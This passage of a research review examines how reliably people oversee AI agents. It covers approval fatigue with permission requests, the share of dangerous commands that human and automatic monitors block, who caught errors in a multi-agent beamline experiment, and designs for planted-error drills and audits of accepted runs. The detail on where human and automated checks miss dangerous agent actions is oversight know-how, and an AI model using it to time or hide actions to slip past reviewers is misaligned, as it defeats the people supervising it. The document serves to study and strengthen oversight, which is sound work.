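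Hyrax, a company blog, reports from Anthropic's data that users reject 39% of plans, and concludes that developers read plans carefully but click through individual requests by reflex. Users could reject that many plans without reading them more carefully than individual requests, because a plan contains many decisions and an objection to any of them is a reason to reject it. If a user objects to 3% of individual decisions, and her objections are independent, she will reject a plan with 16 decisions 39% of the time. People may also reject a plan just to refine it.

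Approval rates also leave out people who no longer receive requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid constant approvals: isolating the agent so that it can't do much damage, or switching off permission requests. Earlier Anthropic data summarised on jc-aiwiki show that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

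Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. They may have stopped approving every step and started intervening when something looked wrong. The data don't show whether this is a better use of their attention, though it could be. Users also interrupt because they have changed their minds, and people who remain active for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start.

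Researchers need requests they know to be dangerous to measure detection. Hyrax describes one such test, in which people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is much more direct evidence than the 97% approval rate that people check less carefully as a session goes on. Anthropic's automatic system blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

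The 13.6% is also far below the 60% of overreach that people blocked in the permission experiment. This may be partly because the experiment's requests described everyday actions, such as buying a lounge pass, whose consequences are easier to understand than those of a command. The programmer Willison accepts that people can't safely approve actions every few steps, but points out that the automatic system would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

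### Who caught the errors at an X-ray beamline

Researchers rarely trace errors in real work to the people or agents who made and caught them. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues did this in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) for three experiments at a beamline, a facility that directs intense X-rays at a sample to study its structure. One scientist worked with a lead agent and four specialist agents. The specialists ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and plotted the results. The sessions lasted more than 50 hours in total.

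Nobody planted any errors. Afterwards, Claude Opus 5.5 searched the complete transcripts for *corrections*, messages showing that an earlier claim or action was wrong. It made two separate passes, and if only one pass found a correction, at least two of three further checks had to confirm it. For each correction, the model then identified which participant made the error, which first caught it and which reported the fix.

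The analysis found 392 corrections. Two OpenAI models checked the whole chain of events behind each correction; one agreed with 84% of the chains and the other with 79%. A human annotator agreed with 18 of 21 chains.

For errors made by the specialist agents, the results were:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that somebody caught | 24 | 64 | 57 |
| Caught by the scientist | 3 (12%) | 8 (12%) | 15 (26%) |
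| Caught by the lead agent | 12 (50%) | 31 (48%) | 23 (40%) |
| Caught by the agent that made the error | 8 (33%) | 14 (22%) | 17 (30%) |
| Caught by another specialist agent | 1 (4%) | 11 (17%) | 2 (4%) |

The scientist's 12%, 12% and 26% are shares of the errors that somebody caught, so the scientist's detection rate could be lower. If the specialists made another 57 errors in the third experiment that nobody noticed, the scientist caught 13% of all the errors in it. But the figures could also understate the scientist's ability, because only the first to catch an error gets credit. If the lead agent pointed out a mistake a minute before the scientist would have seen it, the scientist's share went down.

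The scientist's share may have been higher in the third experiment because the work was different, or by chance. The records cover only one scientist, so others might have done better or worse. Many of the errors were small, and between 32% and 41% of all corrections required only correcting a belief, such as what a setting was, rather than repairing something. The scientist also made mistakes, such as giving the wrong data folder, and the agents caught 19 of the 21 on record.

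In the third experiment, the agents were supposed to be able to place measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent had confirmed this setting. But the scientist saw on a plot that the measurements still lay on a grid with points 0.05 mm apart, an error that checking the setting alone would not have revealed. The specialist agent responsible then found and fixed the fault in its code.

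Luthra and colleagues suggest that people and agents tend to find different errors. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the scientist noticed results that made no physical sense.

### Where everyday records agree with the experiments

People check selectively in everyday use, as they did in the live Magentic-UI sessions. Many of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed look closely only at requests that seem risky or unexpected.

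Everyday users also rely heavily on checking the final result. About 52% of the practitioners who answered the permission questions check the result once the agent has finished, and one developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that only the end mattered. This can work well when the person knows what a correct result should look like, as at the beamline, where the scientist could recognise a suspicious pattern on a plot. People calculating the savings from an aquarium pass didn't know what total to expect.

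These percentages are shares of different totals. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people detected 45% of all the planted defects. The scientist's 26% is a share of only the errors that somebody caught, and the 83% figure for people who immediately noticed damage to their files covers only cases that became public. The difference between 45% and 26% therefore doesn't mean that people are worse at catching errors in real work.

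The sources also differ in what they count as an error. An unclear instruction from the developer caused about 15% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found, so in those cases the agent may have done something reasonable that the developer didn't want. Most of the experiments used fixed requirements.

To estimate a detection rate from everyday logs, researchers would have to look for errors in the sessions where nobody objected. For example, they could run new tests on code that developers had accepted and have independent programmers review it. They would also need to ask the developers about any errors found, because some developers may have noticed a problem and decided it wasn't worth fixing.

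## How well laboratory results carry over to deployment

In the controlled study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people caught 54% of an agent's wrong answers. Whether they would do as well at home or at work depends on the study's *ecological validity*, which is how closely its conditions match ordinary use. Experiments differ from ordinary use in many ways, some of which probably make people look better at catching errors than they are, and others worse.

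### Being told to look for errors

When researchers ask a participant whether a result is correct, they also hint that it might not be. Participants may then behave as they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. The hint and the demand effect should both raise detection rates in the laboratory. Many participants in Microsoft's controlled study redid the task themselves in a browser, and several wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life. One admitted that they "can shut [their] brain off" when using such systems.

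When Bappy and colleagues gave 14 professional developers a programming task without mentioning security, only two caught a security problem. This result can't be compared directly with the Microsoft study's because the tasks were too different.

Letting people bring their own work doesn't remove the effect of being watched. The developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) supervised agents on tasks they had chosen, but spent the 40 minutes thinking aloud in front of a researcher. The paper acknowledges that this may have changed how they worked.

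*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes a field experiment designed to isolate one effect of being observed. The researcher hired 450 people through Upwork to categorise images, and they could change their answers after seeing an AI's recommendation. Workers knew that the firm would use a specialist's feedback in deciding which 30% of them to offer a second job at double the pay. The experiment varied what the specialist could see. In one version, the specialist saw only the worker's accuracy, not how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Researchers could study how people check an agent's work in the same way, by hiring them for an ordinary job and varying whether anyone will look at how they did the checking.

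### Checking someone else's task

Participants usually check work that somebody else wanted, so laboratory detection rates for some errors are probably lower than they would be in deployment. In the live Magentic-UI study, only two people found out that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whereas a user asking on behalf of their own family would know where it lived. Three participants in the later controlled study disagreed with assumptions on the agent's list and would have changed them if they had been working to their own standards.

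*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) makes a similar point about experiments on algorithm-assisted decisions. In one, people estimated the number of jellybeans in a picture with an algorithm's help. They had hardly any information that the algorithm lacked, whereas people making real decisions often have some.

Borrowed tasks can also distort the false alarm rate. One question in AssistantBench, the source of Microsoft's tasks, involves comparing shipping prices, and its official answer assumes that the parcel isn't going to a home address. Someone sending a parcel to a house would be right to reject that answer, but an experimenter would score the rejection as a false alarm.

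However, task owners don't always know more than study participants. People often delegate a task because they don't understand it, like the developer who shipped a feature in an unfamiliar programming language. An owner may also skim a request she thinks she remembers, while a participant has to read it. Owning the task therefore helps most clearly with errors that conflict with the user's circumstances or preferences. It would help much less with an error like the missing film in Microsoft's study, which anyone would have to look up.

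### Low stakes

Participants in laboratory studies face no serious consequences for accepting a wrong answer. One participant in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues said the tasks "felt low stakes", so they hadn't felt the need to try as hard. This suggests that laboratory studies underestimate how often people catch mistakes when the consequences are serious. Several experiments have tested this idea by paying participants for accuracy.

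*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reported an experiment in which 114 people accepted wrong advice from an AI less often when the bonus was higher. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this with many more people. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In three of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

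| People with access to AI advice | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2: correct answers | 10% | 17% |
| Study 2: advice requested, out of 6 questions | 5.44 | 4.93 |
| Study 3, with a reminder of the stakes before each question: correct answers | 11% | 16% |
| Study 3: advice requested, out of 6 questions | 5.27 | 4.53 |
| Study 4, with advice shown automatically: correct answers | 7% | 14% |

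Financial incentives helped only a little. In Studies 2 and 3, people without access to AI got between 27% and 33% of the answers right, far more than people who had both the AI and the incentive. In Study 2, the incentive hardly changed how confident people with access to AI advice were.

Since the advice was almost always wrong, these experiments can't show whether money also made people reject good advice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) suggests that it can. Two bonus schemes cut a measure of reliance on AI advice from 0.505 to 0.130 and 0.199. Reliance fell where people were better than the AI, as intended, but also where the AI was better. Some participants solved tasks themselves just to get the bonus, even when they agreed with the AI. An incentive like this mostly makes people less willing to accept any advice, rather than better at telling good advice from bad.

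In one experiment, people with more at stake took longer over each case but followed more of an AI's wrong advice. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose an invented disease in pictures of computer-generated creatures, with advice from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. One group read that the disease was life-threatening and believed they could lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. The other group read that the disease was mild, and had £1.50 at stake and an easier target. Johnson suggests that people who couldn't verify their own judgement deferred to the AI under pressure.

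With real stakes, users would probably catch more mistakes where they have a good way to check, because extra effort is most useful when it can produce new evidence. A user with €250 at risk can open the hotel's rate page, and a programmer can run another test, but looking longer at an ambiguous picture may not settle anything. Laboratory conditions may already be realistic for the many everyday tasks with little at stake.

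### Time limits, short runs and unusual participants

A time limit can lower detection only if people would otherwise have kept checking. The five-minute limit in Microsoft's controlled study was soft, and people took less than four minutes per answer on average, so the limit probably explains few of the missed errors. Users in deployment also have deadlines. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues became "more mindless" when rushing, and on a busy workday users may have less than five uninterrupted minutes to check an answer.

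The length of the agent's run probably biases results in the other direction. The web runs recorded for the HANSEL study averaged about 12 steps, while the median coding session in SWE-chat had 59 actions. A longer run has more places for an error to hide, so short laboratory runs may make checking look easier than it is. No experiment covered here tested this directly by hiding the same error in runs of different lengths. Real users also get more chances to discover an error later, for example when a hotel sends its confirmation. A one-hour session can therefore overstate how many errors people catch before accepting the work and understate how many they catch eventually.

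How unusual participants affect a study's results depends on what they know. Microsoft's participants worked at a technology firm and had used agents before, so they were probably better than most people at reading a trace. That wouldn't help them recognise the wrong dog genome files, which a geneticist might spot at once. Wider research on reliance usually recruits lay people and crowd workers, according to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), so it could underestimate how well professionals check work in their own field. About a third of the studies the review examined also simulated the AI.

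### Planted errors and older agents

Planted errors could bias the detection rate either way, because researchers decide how hard the errors are to find. In the coding experiment, people usually fixed the billing defect but hardly ever the timetable defect, a difference the researchers had not noticed when they piloted the tasks. A planted error may also not be a real error for everyone. Hutchison and colleagues call their planted lines of code "inconsistent" with what the student was doing, because a student could accept such a line and still turn it into working code later.

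Laboratory studies probably overstate how often people catch mistakes in deployment, because they used older agents. Those agents made more mistakes, which kept people alert, and many of the mistakes may have been easier to see. There is little evidence that they were easier to see. In Microsoft's study of three displays, which used GPT-4o, people recognized 36 of 69 wrong answers (52%). In the later controlled study, which used GPT-5, they caught 26 of 48 (54%). But the tasks and displays were different, and the researchers selected the wrong answers in both studies, so the similar rates are weak evidence about the errors a newer agent makes in ordinary work.

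### Using an agent for months

Most experiments last an hour or two. With practice, people might learn where an agent tends to fail, but they might also become careless. Eight of the twelve participants in the live Magentic-UI study expected to learn, with more time, what the system could do and where to focus their checks.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for carelessness in reviews of *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a software project that somebody checks before they go in. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. About 52% of reviewers approved more often in the second half, and 28% less often. Comments on specific lines fell from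 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' changes didn't get smaller either. But Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, and developers updated the agents during the study. If the code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and would have had fewer faults to comment on. The drop in comments is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than it first seems.

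In surveys for *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), one developer recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously" six months earlier, while another now spent more time checking whether code was correct, secure and maintainable. Among people who answered both surveys, work shifted towards verification overall.

A single session may overstate how often people catch mistakes in deployment if they later stop looking, and understate it if they learn what to look for. Hyrax describes a test in which people blocked far fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more approval requests, so carelessness seems the bigger risk with such requests.

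### The same cases in a clinic and a laboratory

The most direct way to measure the gap between the laboratory and deployment is to give people the same errors in both. None of the agent studies covered here did this, but the mammography study by Evans and colleagues comes close. Radiologists missed far more of the same cancers in their clinic than in a laboratory session. If the same were true of checking an agent's work, laboratory studies would considerably overstate how many errors people catch in deployment. But cancers were also far more common in the laboratory session, and that may explain the difference rather than the artificial setting.

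*Radiologist Self-training* offers some evidence that where people do the work matters little. It compared how 335 Australian radiologists read mammogram test sets at workshops (325 readings) and at their own clinics (237 readings). Overall, performance did not differ significantly. But the radiologists knew they were reading test cases in both settings, so the study can't show how people perform when they think the work is real.

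### Planting errors in real work

Evans and colleagues also showed that researchers can test people during their ordinary work. All the radiologists gave written consent beforehand, and each read about eight test cases among their real ones. The researchers gave the test cases invented names and record numbers and kept the results out of official records. If a radiologist tried to enter a final abnormal report, a message revealed that the case was a test. None of the radiologists reported recognising a test case before it was revealed, so asking for consent doesn't have to ruin the test if the cases are rare enough.

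Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose something similar for AI advice. In a "reliance drill", an organisation secretly puts a mistake into an AI's output and sees whether the user rejects it, much as companies send staff fake phishing emails. For an agent, a study could work like this:

1. Users agree to take part for several weeks. They know that some outputs will contain planted errors, but not which ones.
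2. Researchers choose mistakes that the agent really makes, in tasks where they can undo the damage.
3. The software plants an error only occasionally, and before any irreversible step. In the Lyon example, the booking summary might show Saturday instead of Friday.
4. If the user approves the summary, the software stops the booking, tells her about the error and restores the right date.
5. Researchers record how she handles correct outputs too, so that they can calculate a false alarm rate.
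6. Afterwards, they check for harm and explain the results to her.

Telling her at once, as in step 4, makes her more alert for a while. Waiting until the end of the study would avoid this, but in the meantime she might arrange to meet someone on the wrong day.

According to Hunter and colleagues, a drill that interrupts normal work without warning gives the most realistic result, but a separate test environment is safer. A hospital manager could time drills to avoid emergencies, or let doctors suspend them. The researchers consider any drill outside a training environment too dangerous in some work, such as the control of nuclear weapons.

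Consent is also harder to settle at work than in a laboratory. Hutchison and colleagues tested students who had agreed to join a study but didn't know about the planted lines, and a university ethics board approved the deception. Little could go wrong in that classroom exercise, but a planted error at work could reach customers or colleagues who never agreed to take part.

Planted errors may also harm staff. Hunter and colleagues warn that people could become anxious, start rejecting good advice, or switch to AI tools that nobody monitors. Mitchell and colleagues, who also recommend planted errors, acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate staff. Independent researchers could guard against this by keeping each person's results and giving the employer only averages. People may also learn to catch the planted errors without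 getting better at catching others.

### Auditing the runs that users accepted

Studies that plant errors don't measure how many of the agent's own mistakes users miss. Researchers can estimate that by checking a random sample of the runs that users accepted.

Suppose the staff of a company accept 1,000 runs in a month and reject 80. Auditors check all the rejected runs and find that 60 were wrong and 20 were correct. They also check 100 of the accepted runs, chosen at random, and find 4 that are wrong. The estimated number of missed errors is then:

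1,000 × 4/100 = 40

| | Rejected by users | Accepted by users (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong runs | 60 | 40 |
| Correct runs | 20 | 960 |

Users therefore caught 60 of about 100 errors, a detection rate of 60%. They rejected 20 of about 980 correct runs, a false alarm rate of 2%. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.3 and a criterion of about +0.9, neither of which could have been calculated from ordinary logs.

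The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only four errors. The 95% interval for 4 out of 100 is 1.1% to 9.9%, so users may have missed anywhere from 11 to 99 errors. The detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 38% (60/(60 + 99)) to 85% (60/(60 + 11)). If a few users made most of the mistakes, the uncertainty is even greater.

Auditing 400 accepted runs and finding 16 errors would narrow the range for the detection rate to about 48% to 72%. If the auditors found no errors in 100 runs, users could still have missed up to 36 errors in all, and the detection rate could be as low as 62%.

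Auditors make mistakes as well. If they find only 80% of the errors in their sample, and they found four, there were probably five, which lowers the estimated detection rate to 55%. If instead they find every error but wrongly mark 1% of correct runs as errors, about one of the four is a false alarm, and the estimate rises to 67%. Auditors should have more evidence than the trace, such as the hotel's own records, and shouldn't know which runs the user accepted. They should also ask the user about each apparent error, since she may have noticed it and decided she didn't mind.

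Some users fix a mistake without rejecting the run, so the interface needs to record these corrections. For example, if users caught 60 of 120 errors by rejecting runs and fixed another 20 without doing so, the detection rate would be 80 out of 120, or 67%, rather than 50%.

Researchers can audit a larger share of risky runs, but they then have to weight the results. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 accepted runs involved payments. Auditors check 50 of these and find 3 errors, then check 50 of the other 900 and find 1. The estimate is 100 × 3/50 + 900 × 1/50, or 24 missed errors. Without weighting, the estimate would be 40.

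Auditing accepted runs mainly takes skilled labour. At half an hour per run, 100 runs take 50 hours and 400 take 200. Planting errors takes less labour for the same precision. If users catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate is about 45% to 74%, similar to the interval from the larger audit. But this estimate applies only to the kinds of errors the researchers planted, so it would help to copy mistakes found in an earlier audit.

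Audits also intrude on privacy, because auditors may have to read users' emails or company files. Users could exclude sensitive runs, but then the sample would no longer represent all their work.

### Following users for weeks

Researchers could repeat the audits and planted errors over several weeks to see whether people become more careful or less. A change in detection could still come from an update to the agent, as in the pull-request study. To rule this out, researchers could randomly assign half of the participants to start using the agent in week one and the other half in week five. In week five, everyone would use the same version, but only half would have a month's experience with it. If both groups got the same planted errors that week, a difference in how many they caught would show the effect of experience.
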